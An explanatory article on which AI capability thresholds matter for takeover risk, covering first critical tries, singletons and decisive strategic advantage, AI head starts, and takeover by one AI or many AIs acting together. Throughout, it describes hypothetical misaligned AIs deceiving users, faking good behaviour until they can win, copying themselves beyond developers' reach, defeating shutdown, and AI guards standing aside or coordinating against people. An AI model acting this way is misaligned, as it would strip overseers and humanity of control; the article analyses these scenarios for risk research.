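# Which AI capability thresholds matter most for takeover risk

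## What it means for a capability threshold to make misalignment decisive

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, with or without killing people. Whether one could happen depends partly on what AI systems aim at and partly on what they can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the possible consequences of a system's behaviour change in kind. Researchers have proposed several for takeover, and they disagree about which ability matters, whether a single system must have it, and how far ahead of the danger people would need to notice it.

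A capability threshold makes misalignment decisive if, once a system crosses it, nobody can correct the system's flaws. Suppose that training has left a chatbot with the unintended goal of winning its users' approval, and that it deceives them when deception works better than the truth. Some users get bad advice, perhaps very bad advice, before the company finds out, takes the chatbot offline and retrains it. Now suppose that a far more capable system has the same goal. It treats anyone who might withdraw approval as an obstacle, runs copies of itself on computers its developers cannot reach, and defeats its engineers' attempts to shut it down.

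Both systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend and would reject. (A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug because it knows no pharmacology is incompetent, which is a different problem.) Only the second system could bring about a takeover. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses "takeover" only for AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. That excludes a small group of humans using AI to seize power for themselves, and a world that AI has made too complicated for people to steer. Bales separates three things that people might lose. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, people lose the means to build decent lives. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Control over humanity's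 future mostly concerns disenfranchisement, which, under Bales's division, people could suffer while their daily lives remained comfortable.

### The first critical try

Much of the argument about thresholds grew out of a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later tried to define such a try. His *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) ties it to the first moment at which an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to disempower all humans if it tries. Until developers build such an AI, if they ever do, people are safe from takeover whatever the AI wants, because any attempt would fail. After that, they are safe only if the AI does not choose to take over. People might not know that the first critical try was happening,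 and more capable systems would bring further tries after it.

Misalignment becomes decisive at the capability threshold where a lack of ability no longer prevents an AI from taking over. Above that threshold, whether it takes over depends on its goals, so a flaw in those goals can lead to a takeover.

Such a threshold also makes an AI's safety hard to test. Developers can train and test an AI only in situations where bad behaviour would be survivable, but they need it to behave well in situations where bad behaviour would not be. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Directly testing whether an AI would refuse a real chance to take over would require giving it one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the same divide as "Before" and "After" in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book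 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine testing a co-worker's fitness to be dictator of a country by making him mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up. Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a chance to seize power, but an AI that fell for the trick would be less capable than the one they need to worry about.

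The phrase "first critical try" implies less than people often assume, as Carlsmith's examples show. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether it contains a deadly poison, because the drinker couldn't learn from failure, but nobody minds because poison is so unlikely. The same is true of a small scientific experiment near a supervolcano. By definition, humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, however unlikely it was. People can still learn from AI failures that fall short of catastrophe, for instance by catching a system in a failed takeover attempt. Humans also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing.

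None of this shows how likely failure is with AI. The water bottle example shows that an irreversible mistake can be very improbable, but not that a mistake with AI is. Lesser failures help to the extent that their lessons still hold for a system that could win. The moon landing worked because engineers could practise in conditions enough like the real ones, and people disagree about whether AI developers can do that. Carlsmith adds that someone may be very unsure whether an AI is scheming, that is, faking good behaviour to gain power later, when in fact the training method never produces schemers. In that case every way of proceeding would have been safe, however reckless it looked at the time.

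Yudkowsky bases his pessimism on how badly first attempts go in fields that are much better understood than AI. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he recounts the loss of the Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe that lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. The probe was lost even though NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test hardware on the ground. He also argues that lending somebody ten dollars does not reveal whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worth it.

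Several people replying to that essay accepted that there would be critical tries and said the real disagreement was over how much of what developers learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, said that each level of AI ability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, but he expects that earlier work with less capable AIs can lower that chance substantially. Commenters on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* had a similar exchange. One pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of setting need not matter. Another expected abilities to grow gradually, with misaligned systems failing visibly and on a growing scale long before any of them could kill everyone. On this view, if things still went wrong, humanity would have had many shots and missed them all. The other side replied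 that gradual growth does not remove the gap between weaker systems and those that could take over, because however many times developers improve their methods for catching a scheming AI, they cannot try them on one that can really take over until it exists.

That answer seems right but incomplete. Even a smooth path to the threshold ends with a step that nobody has tested, but the size of that step matters a great deal, and we can't learn it from the space probe or the exported machine. Someone can believe in the threshold and still be fairly hopeful about crossing it. For example, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98% likely.

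### Ability, circumstances and what follows from them

Whether an AI is able to take over depends partly on the AI and partly on everything around it, so an engineer could not determine this, even in principle, by testing the AI alone.

Whether an AI could take over depends on its ability relative to the world's defences. A hacking test measures what a system can do against a fixed set of targets, but whether it can break into a particular bank depends on that bank's defences, which other AI systems may have strengthened. Karnofsky (2024) makes this point about fraud in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. If an AI became very useful to swindlers, early cases might push banks to spend more on detection, using the same sort of AI, before the losses grew too large. Bales applies the point to takeover, arguing that people under attack would fight back with whatever AI systems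 they still controlled, and that even inferior ones might narrow the gap. So the same model could be over the threshold in a poorly defended world but not in a well-defended one. The threshold can also fall while the model stays the same, if governments and companies hand over armies and infrastructure to AI. Carlsmith concludes that the rest of the world should be kept strong enough relative to each AI that no single system is ever in a position to win.

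A system's options depend on where it is deployed as well as on its abilities. The same model has far fewer options on an isolated computer than with the passwords to a power grid. Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue, and he notes that an AI needs to behave well only in the ones it will actually meet, not in every one imaginable. Developers can limit these situations by choosing what to connect a system to. That choice almost entirely determines how dangerous a weak system is, but it matters less as ability grows and may matter very little for a strong enough system. A good enough manipulator might be dangerous to talk to, and a good enough hacker might be dangerous to run at all behind ordinary computer security.

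An ability that would help in one takeover scenario may not be necessary for takeover in general, and even a necessary ability may not be sufficient. Skill at persuasion, for example, might be indispensable to an AI whose plan depends on human helpers but irrelevant to one that controls robots. Bales thinks much of the literature makes this kind of mistake by arguing that AI systems might gain vast power while giving little attention to whether humans would lose theirs. Someone can gain power to do things without taking it from others. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential, and other people also benefit from the cure.

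Bales also sees a problem with the idea that AI systems would seek control over people to use their labour and prevent their resistance. Systems that are too weak could not gain that control, while systems strong enough to gain it might have no motive to, because they might neither need human labour nor fear human resistance. This route therefore requires AI ability to fall between the two, in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, and he is not sure that this zone exists. Even within it, trade might serve an AI better than force. The danger remains because there are other routes, such as AI systems taking resources that people need. Overall, he concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case for expecting power on that scale is still speculative.

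Crossing a capability threshold is therefore never sufficient for takeover. An AI above the threshold would still leave humanity in charge if it had good goals, or if it had bad goals but a better option than taking over. At most, a threshold marks a level of ability that would be enough for takeover given the motive and the right circumstances.

### Why "AGI" and "superintelligence" are poor markers

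Public discussion usually places the danger at "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), an AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, or at "superintelligence", one that greatly surpasses them. Both terms describe an AI's absolute ability across a wide range of tasks, but not the state of the world's defences or what the AI is connected to.

AGI may be neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover. Bales observes that several systems, each better than humans in a different domain, might cooperate to seize power, in which case takeover would not require a generally capable system. No human today could take over the world without help from other humans, so an AI that only matched one human in everything could not do it either. A human-level AI might be dangerous because it can run in a million copies, but the term "AGI" doesn't cover that. A superintelligent AI is probably past the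 threshold, but possibly so far past it that using superintelligence as the marker would give no warning before the danger arrived.

One participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* expected AI to develop cybersecurity and bioweapons-relevant skills at different stages. They saw progress as a continuum with no clear point at which anyone reaches AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, has also criticised "AGI" as a forecasting target.

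### What a good threshold should do

One of the more specific candidates is the ability to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Others are the ability of many AIs to take over together and strategic skill beyond that of the best human groups. Two more concern automation, either of a given share of cognitive work or of AI research. Another is self-sufficiency, where AI systems and their machines could keep going if every human died. There is also the point after which human action comes too late, which could arrive before any takeover does.

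Knowing what capability thresholds are for helps in comparing them. Karnofsky discusses commitments of the form "if an AI model has this capability, these protections must be in place", with development delayed if they are not. He calls the capabilities that trigger these commitments tripwires, and his criteria for choosing them adapt well to takeover risk.

A capability threshold should reflect the danger that the capability creates. Karnofsky asks for a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how an AI with the capability would expose society to a risk it does not already face. For takeover, that means a believable path from the capability to the loss of human control.

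People should also be able to recognise the threshold in advance. Karnofsky suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For example, to test whether an AI could guide an amateur to a biological weapon, testers could have it guide one through a harmless task of equal difficulty. An AI that fails easier versions presumably lacks the dangerous ability. One that passes the limit eval might still lack it, but with no harder test left, he thinks developers should act as though the AI may have it. This approach is poorly suited to takeover, because no harmless task is known to be as hard as defeating humanity. Evaluators have to look for earlier signs instead, and Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) introduces two papers that use "precursory capabilities" to make existing thresholds easier to apply. The *International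 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict how systems behave in the real world.

The last requirement is that a threshold leave time to act. Some of the protections Karnofsky has in mind, such as securing a model against theft by capable attackers or gaining real assurance that it will not go rogue, could take years to develop. A useful threshold therefore has to be set somewhat below the dangerous level of capability, where the evidence is weaker and a burdensome response is harder to justify.

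These demands conflict. The ability to take over is the very danger a threshold should track, but nobody can test for it safely, and finding it in a finished system leaves little time to respond. The share of work that AI can automate should be easier to follow from year to year, but it is much more loosely connected to takeover.

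## The ability to form a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one of the earliest candidate thresholds, the ability to become the world's only supreme power. He used two terms to describe it, "singleton" and "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), which later writers often conflate.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code could be one if it spread everywhere, included a rule to favour others who followed it, and was detailed enough to coordinate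 the whole world's behaviour. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

A singleton could leave people to run their own lives. Bostrom imagines a machine that guarantees security and a few other background conditions but otherwise goes almost unnoticed. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every country would rather not be in. They could be good, bad or neutral. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, though not necessarily through AI.

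Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added the second term, decisive strategic advantage (DSA). A project has a DSA if its technological and other advantages are enough for it to achieve complete world domination. The project could be a company or a government with an AI working for it, whereas in Carlsmith's account of first critical tries, the AI itself holds the advantage. A government with a perfectly obedient AI might therefore have a DSA in Bostrom's sense without being in any danger from the AI.

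### Having the power, using it, and what follows

Having a DSA, using it, forming a singleton and causing human extinction can each happen without some of the others.

| Case | Does anyone have a DSA? | Does the holder use it? | Does a singleton form? | Do humans die out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries create a world government by treaty | Not beforehand | No | Yes | No |
| An AI could overpower everyone but leaves people in charge | Yes | No | Only if it also keeps rivals down | No |
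| The United States has the only atomic bombs, 1945 to 1949 | Disputed | No | No | No |
| An AI releases a plague that kills everyone, then breaks down itself | Not in Bostrom's sense | No | No | Yes |

An AI that could rule the world but chooses not to may still be a singleton. Bostrom defines a singleton by what it can prevent, so an AI that quietly stopped anyone from catching up with it would count as one even if elected governments made every other decision. If it let others catch up, it would lose its decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and no singleton would form. An AI could also end humanity's future without ever being able to dominate the world, as the plague case shows. It would still have a DSA on Carlsmith's definition, because killing everyone is one way of disempowering them.

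The American nuclear monopoly comes closest to a real example. Bostrom says the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and then threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival nuclear programme, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann urged at the time. It could also have traded its bombs for a stronger international government, as the Baruch plan of 1946 attempted. Under the plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly, an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and no great power could have vetoed penalties for cheating. Stalin, who expected to be outvoted at the United Nations, rejected the plan.

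It is doubtful that the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant thought that early attacks on Soviet cities, quickly followed by more bombs, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. A third doubted that the Americans could have kept control even if they had won it. The monopoly is better evidence about restraint. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, preventive war never got beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower, who became president after the monopoly had ended, objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

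An AI might not show the same restraint. Bostrom notes that a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion, whereas an AI's goals might make such a gamble attractive. Human conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and shut out the rest, 35 of the 60 can then do the same to the other 25, so everyone has some reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single unified AI would not have this problem. Better technology would also make conquest easier and less destructive, and a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anybody, would find a first strike much more tempting than Truman did. None of this establishes that an AI would want to rule.

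### The argument for putting the threshold here

The case for treating the ability to form a singleton as the threshold that matters most has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Below this level of ability, others can resist a misaligned AI or correct it.
2. Above this level, nobody can.
3. So this is the level at which alignment becomes decisive.

The first premise is only partly true. People could resist an AI successfully and still suffer terribly from it. An AI that helped to spread a disease might kill a tenth of humanity before people shut it down, and the plague in the table would leave nobody to correct the AI. People may also be able to contain an AI but not get rid of it. One member of Grace's reading group argued that a dominant AI would struggle to eliminate every small rival hiding in some niche, and humans would presumably have the same difficulty with a misaligned AI that had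 copied itself widely. Another member replied that a dominant power can tolerate rivals as long as it limits how strong they get. By the same reasoning, humans can live with a misaligned AI in hiding if they notice it and act in time to stop it from growing. The premise also covers only one AI at a time, and several AIs working together might do what none of them could do alone.

The second premise rests on a confusion between a DSA and a singleton. A DSA can run out, as the American monopoly did in four years, because rivals catch up or learn to defend themselves. A singleton might last, and Bostrom thinks one could be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge before it grew. Strictly speaking, the AI becomes impossible to correct only once it has used its advantage. But a misaligned AI that knew it had a DSA and wanted to keep it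 could act as soon as the advantage began to slip, so people could correct it in the meantime only if it let them.

A singleton need not be misaligned. Bostrom lists benefits that a good one might bring, including an end to arms races and to extreme inequality between whoever has a powerful technology and everyone else. His main worry is that a bad singleton ruins a whole civilisation. When a single country goes wrong, its people can emigrate, other countries can intervene or overtake it, and reformers can point to places that are doing better. Under a singleton, there would be no independent country to make any of this possible. Misalignment would therefore be much worse in a singleton than in one company's product, but the lack of alternatives is equally a reason to fear a human dictator whose AI does exactly as he asks.

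The argument therefore sets an upper limit on how capable an AI must be before its goals become decisive. The goals of an AI that can form a singleton are decisive, but those of a less capable AI may be too. The threshold's usefulness also depends on whether any one project is likely to reach it.

### How far ahead a project would have to be

Being very capable is not enough for a DSA, because rivals may be just as capable. Bostrom therefore compares the leader's head start with the length of the "takeoff", his word for the rise from roughly human ability to an ability far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, with none far enough ahead to gain a DSA. If the length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

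To gauge plausible head starts, Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six technologies that mattered to them. The second country trailed the first by about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 months for the fusion bomb, and 60 months for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads, but by only about four months for launching satellites, one month for sending a person into space, and four months for intercontinental missiles. He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. These cases may be a poor guide to software, because all six technologies required factories, test sites or launch pads. Bostrom also notes that British government cryptographers had known since the early 1970s of two central ideas of modern cryptography that academics discovered in 1976 and 1978, so a secret lead in pure ideas can last for years.

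A project may be able to form a singleton even if a rival begins its own takeoff before the project finishes. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with one project six months ahead of the next. Each project's AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

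More generally, let L be the leader's head start and D the time from crossover to strong superintelligence, both in months. If both projects go through the same stages at the same speed, the leader reaches strong superintelligence before the follower reaches the crossover whenever L is greater than D, however long the slow early stage lasts. The follower still reaches superintelligence L months after the leader, so the leader has only that long (six months in the example) to disable its rival before facing an equal.

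All this assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader. Bostrom accepts that imitation usually helps those behind, but he thinks it may help less as the gap grows, because the leader's discoveries might no longer work on the follower's older systems. The leader might also sabotage its competitors or stop its secrets from leaking, which could be easier for an AI because it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

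A member of the reading group asked why a government that was watching closely couldn't run the leader's code as soon as it saw the leader doing so. Another suggested that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. These problems seem likely to delay a follower by weeks or months rather than years. A delay that long would be decisive if takeoff took a few weeks, but would matter much less if it took a few years.

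### The objection that innovation spreads

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the idea that one small project could outrun everybody else. In a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he argues that a team with tiny resources by global standards would have to find a big innovation in AI design, keep it secret, and within days to months become better at innovating or stealing than the rest of the world combined. The rest of the world would have its own AIs and would also be innovating and guarding against theft. Hanson compares this scenario to a comic book supervillain plot.

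Hanson gives fifteen reasons for doubt. He says that the overall design of AI systems has made only a modest difference in sixty years, and that better algorithms seem to follow from better hardware. He thinks minds depend more on a mass of useful detail than on one clever design, and says that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Replying to a reader, Muehlhauser agreed that the studies Hanson cites often support these claims much less strongly than Hanson's wording suggests. Hanson's reasons are also aimed at a sudden insight in a small laboratory, so they have less force against the possibility that a very large company pulls ahead by outspending everyone else on computers.

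In a guest contribution to Grace's post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the related argument that new technologies usually spread, because a small group does further research more slowly than the rest of the world and earns more by selling what it has than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. A critic replied that the team would not have to outproduce the world, since it could overpower the main armies or steal wealth faster than others create it. Christiano thought a rich firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to get away with seizing other people's. But he accepted that a very fast jump in ability could bring a DSA, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

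His estimate depends heavily on the size of the project. By the same arithmetic, a project with $100 billion would need to become only 100 times more productive. Hanson and Christiano make a good case against a small team taking over the world on its own, but their arguments apply much less to one of a few giant projects, or to one backed by a government.

### How large the leads are now

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives some idea of how long current head starts last. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of ability into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the highest score for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median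 time in the lead of about seven weeks.

These numbers make the race look closer than it may be, because they count models rather than developers, and a company keeps its lead when its new model overtakes its old one. Four of the first five record-holders in Epoch AI's data on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came from OpenAI, and the other came from Google DeepMind.

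Some of the changes may also be noise. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks of progress amounts to roughly two points. Epoch's margin of error for a single model is often wider than that. For example, o1's 90% interval runs from about 141 to 144.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their lag behind closed models indicates how quickly an ability becomes available to everyone. Epoch AI earlier put the average lag at three months, and now estimates four months, or 8 points on the index, for the period since January 2026. The four-month figure may be too low, because Epoch compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models* also finds, using tests with private questions, that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

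Current leads seem to last from several weeks to several months. That is much shorter than the Cold War gaps for nuclear bombs and multiple warheads, but similar to those for satellites and intercontinental missiles. With leads this short, nobody would get a DSA from a takeoff whose fast stage lasted several years. But a four-month lead would be longer than the three-month final stage in Bostrom's example. The argument depends on comparing L with D, and the data give a rough value for L but none for D. The data also cover only models that outsiders can test, so a developer that kept its best system for its own research could have a longer lead than the index shows.

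### From a lead to control of the world

Even a large lead has to be turned into power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He compared this to the start of the atomic age, but the comparison doesn't specify what the new weapon would be.

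*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists possible routes to such an advantage: a first strike that destroys an enemy's nuclear forces, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, the capture of industry, social engineering, cyberweapons, nanotechnology, and methods nobody has thought of yet. It proposes judging each by how plausible it is, what materials it needs, how long someone would need to control the AI to use it, and how others could counter it. The opening post does not yet rate any of them. It predicts that the first workable route will use a technology people can already foresee, since such technologies are easier to build, and it cites H. G. Wells, who described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel. One successful prediction is weak evidence for this, because many other predicted superweapons never appeared.

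Any of these routes has to overcome nuclear deterrence. A country is safe from a first strike if its leaders are able and willing to retaliate, enough of its weapons survive, and the retaliation would harm something the attacker cares about. To gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), an attacker has to remove at least one of those conditions. A misaligned AI might find the last one easiest to remove, because the threat of bombing cities would not deter an attacker that didn't value the people in them. It would still have to care about power stations and data centres for as long as it needed them to run. Weapons require materials and physical experiments as well as intelligence, and countries that saw a rival getting close to a DSA might sabotage its AI programme first.

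The post also suggests counting an advantage as a DSA only if its holder would plausibly be willing to use it. That makes sense for predicting what governments will do, but it is a bad definition for thinking about misalignment, where the point is to find out an AI's capabilities before anyone knows its goals.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a disputed precedent for a small force overcoming a much larger one. A member of Grace's reading group argued that Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men, and that two such victories were no fluke. Others pointed out that the Spanish had taken rulers hostage, that diseases they were immune to had killed many of their opponents, and that many local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who wrote a separate essay on the conquests in 2020, replied that an AI would have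 human allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end.

Kokotajlo's reply is good, but it changes what the example supports. If the Spanish won largely by exploiting divisions among their opponents, then better weapons alone might not have been enough, and a more united world would be harder to conquer. The epidemics were luck rather than skill. People also remember these two conquests because they succeeded, so we can't infer from them how often small expeditions failed. The conquests make it believable that a small group could defeat a much larger one, but we can't tell from them how big an advantage it would need.

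A country could also form a singleton more slowly through economic growth, without a secret weapon. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models competition between two economies that both have AGI. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. A country has what Sytsma calls a "decisive economic advantage" when feedback loops like these keep widening the gap, making its rival less and less able to compete.

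He ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, and two patterns came up repeatedly. In one, the economies converge, either because the follower copies the leader's technology or because investment takes time to have an effect. In the other, the loops are strong enough to turn even a modest early lead into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is sufficient for this second pattern but not necessary. The follower has a much better chance of preventing the leader's dominance if it acts while the gap is still small, and little chance once an intelligence explosion is under way.

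This weakens the head-start argument in one respect, since a small lead could grow into dominance without a fast takeoff. But economic dominance is not a DSA, because a poorer country with nuclear weapons can still refuse to obey a richer one. Sytsma does not model war. He also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and works reliably, which leaves out misalignment and loss of control. If the winning country's AI were misaligned, the country's advantage would rest on many AI systems spread across its factories, offices and laboratories, and no single system would have to be dominant.

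## Takeover by one AI or by many

Even if no single AI ever becomes strong enough to defeat the rest of the world, several AIs together might be. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage (DSA), by which he means an ability to disempower all humans. An AI has a unilateral DSA if it could take over without help from any other AI. A set of AIs has a coordination DSA if they are able to work together and would succeed by doing so. The other two kinds, which he calls correlation DSAs, involve no cooperation. A set of AIs has a correlation DSA if humans would lose power whenever enough of the AIs sought it over the same period, each for its own ends. Correlation DSAs are short-term or long-term depending on the length of that period. Carlsmith sets no exact boundary, but he contrasts escapes a few days apart with escapes six months apart.

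| Kind of DSA | Example | What would prevent it | What must go wrong for disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI copies itself around the world and overpowers every army | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to beat any single AI | That one AI tries to take over |
| Coordination | The AIs running several countries' armies and power grids all stop obeying on the same day | Relying less on AIs to restrain other AIs, or stopping them from coordinating | All the AIs in the set try to take over, and they coordinate |
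| Short-term correlation | During a war, AIs in a dozen countries each seize data centres within a few days | Defences that could cope with many AIs going rogue at almost the same time | Many AIs separately choose to seek power within days or weeks of each other |
| Long-term correlation | AIs escape one by one over several years, and people never regain control of them | Noticing and correcting each escape before the next | Many AIs separately choose to seek power over the years, and people fail to correct them |

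Which kind of DSA a group of AIs has depends on how one counts agents. Carlsmith treats copies of a model as a single agent if they have a common origin and want the same outcome for the world. A thousand copies that all want to cover the Earth in solar panels are one agent, but they would be a thousand agents if each wanted power for itself, just as a selfish person's clones would be rivals. Under this definition, AIs from different companies are separate agents even if their goals happen to match.

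Many AIs could rebel together without arranging it, though this would be unlikely if they all had to act at the same moment. A war or a natural disaster could give many of them an opening at once. One AI's visible attempt could also prompt others to act, because it might weaken human defences, provoke a crackdown that would leave AIs that had waited worse off, or appear to be succeeding. Cutting communication between AIs would not prevent any of this, so Carlsmith thinks a short-term correlation DSA is harder to avoid than a coordination DSA. Attempts spread over a longer period require less of a coincidence but give people more time to respond. If one AI escapes in January and another in July, people may have fully recovered from the first escape before the second.

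### Why restraining one AI may empower several

One obvious way to keep an AI from having a unilateral DSA is to have other AIs keep watch on it, but this may only replace one danger with another. Carlsmith's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. At some point, developers will build an AI so powerful that only other powerful AIs can keep it from having a unilateral DSA.
2. If those other AIs stopped restraining it, it could take over.
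3. So if all these AIs are able to coordinate, they have a coordination DSA.

The first premise is believable because people may need AIs to deal with other AIs. A bank might need a superhuman security system to keep out a superhuman hacker. A company might need one AI to supervise another whose work no employee can follow, and a country might need an automated army to hold off another automated army.

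On the first premise, the AIs restraining the dangerous one would only have to stand aside to let it through. How many would have to do so depends on how many more there are than are needed to stop it. If any one of five could stop it alone, all five would have to stand aside, but if stopping it took all five, it would be enough for one to stand aside.

Carlsmith points out that being able to restrain an AI does not imply being able to coordinate with it. For example, a security system can lock out an intruder without being able to send it a private message. AIs with enough combined power to take over may therefore be unable to organise a takeover if they can't exchange messages, or if people can read every message between them. Carlsmith thinks that preventing coordination could be an important line of defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman. He expects it to be difficult with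 much more capable ones, especially where people can't understand what the AIs are doing. AIs acting as guards might also choose not to intervene, each for its own reasons and without coordinating, which would be a correlated failure.

The first premise also has exceptions. Some of the protection could come from AI systems that are not agents, such as one that flags suspicious network traffic but has no goals. Some could come from ordinary tools whose workings people can check, from technology that makes defence much easier than attack, or from humans, perhaps helped by detailed computer emulations of human brains. Carlsmith still finds the premise likely overall. But these alternatives can be useful without completely replacing AI guards, as long as they are strong enough that the AIs would lose even if every guard changed sides.

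### How many human-level AIs might be enough

The members of such a group might not need to be superhuman. In his blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together. He asks readers to imagine another planet whose huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people is trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

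His estimate of how many AIs there might be relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computation that went into training could therefore run one copy for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

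or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. If the training had taken only three months, the same computers could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

These inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky took them from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computation needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain, and he assumed that such an AI would arrive fairly early, around 2036. He also assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate instead would cut the number of copies to 30 million. However, Karnofsky says that using all of the report's central assumptions would raise the number, because the AI would then arrive later and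 take more computation to train. The population could also grow after the first year, as the AIs earned money to rent more computers and found ways to run more copies on each one.

Switching off the servers might not stop a takeover. Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, as people planning a revolution often do. He expects that by then they would have some computers that humans could not easily shut down, perhaps because human allies owned them. He also doubts that a balance of power between companies or governments would help, because it would fail if the AIs on every side preferred each other to their owners. Running only a few AIs might not be safe either, since an escaped AI would have plenty of unused computers to run on and little competition for them.

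Karnofsky's argument is about what AIs could do if they wanted to overthrow humanity and were willing to coordinate, and it leaves open whether they would. He states these assumptions openly, but says little about how the AIs would coordinate beyond suggesting that they could email each other. If he is right, AIs could take over without any single system being superintelligent, and the threshold for takeover depends on the supply of computers as well as on how capable each AI is. Under Carlsmith's way of counting, 300 million copies with one shared goal would be a single agent with a unilateral DSA, even if no copy were more capable than a person.

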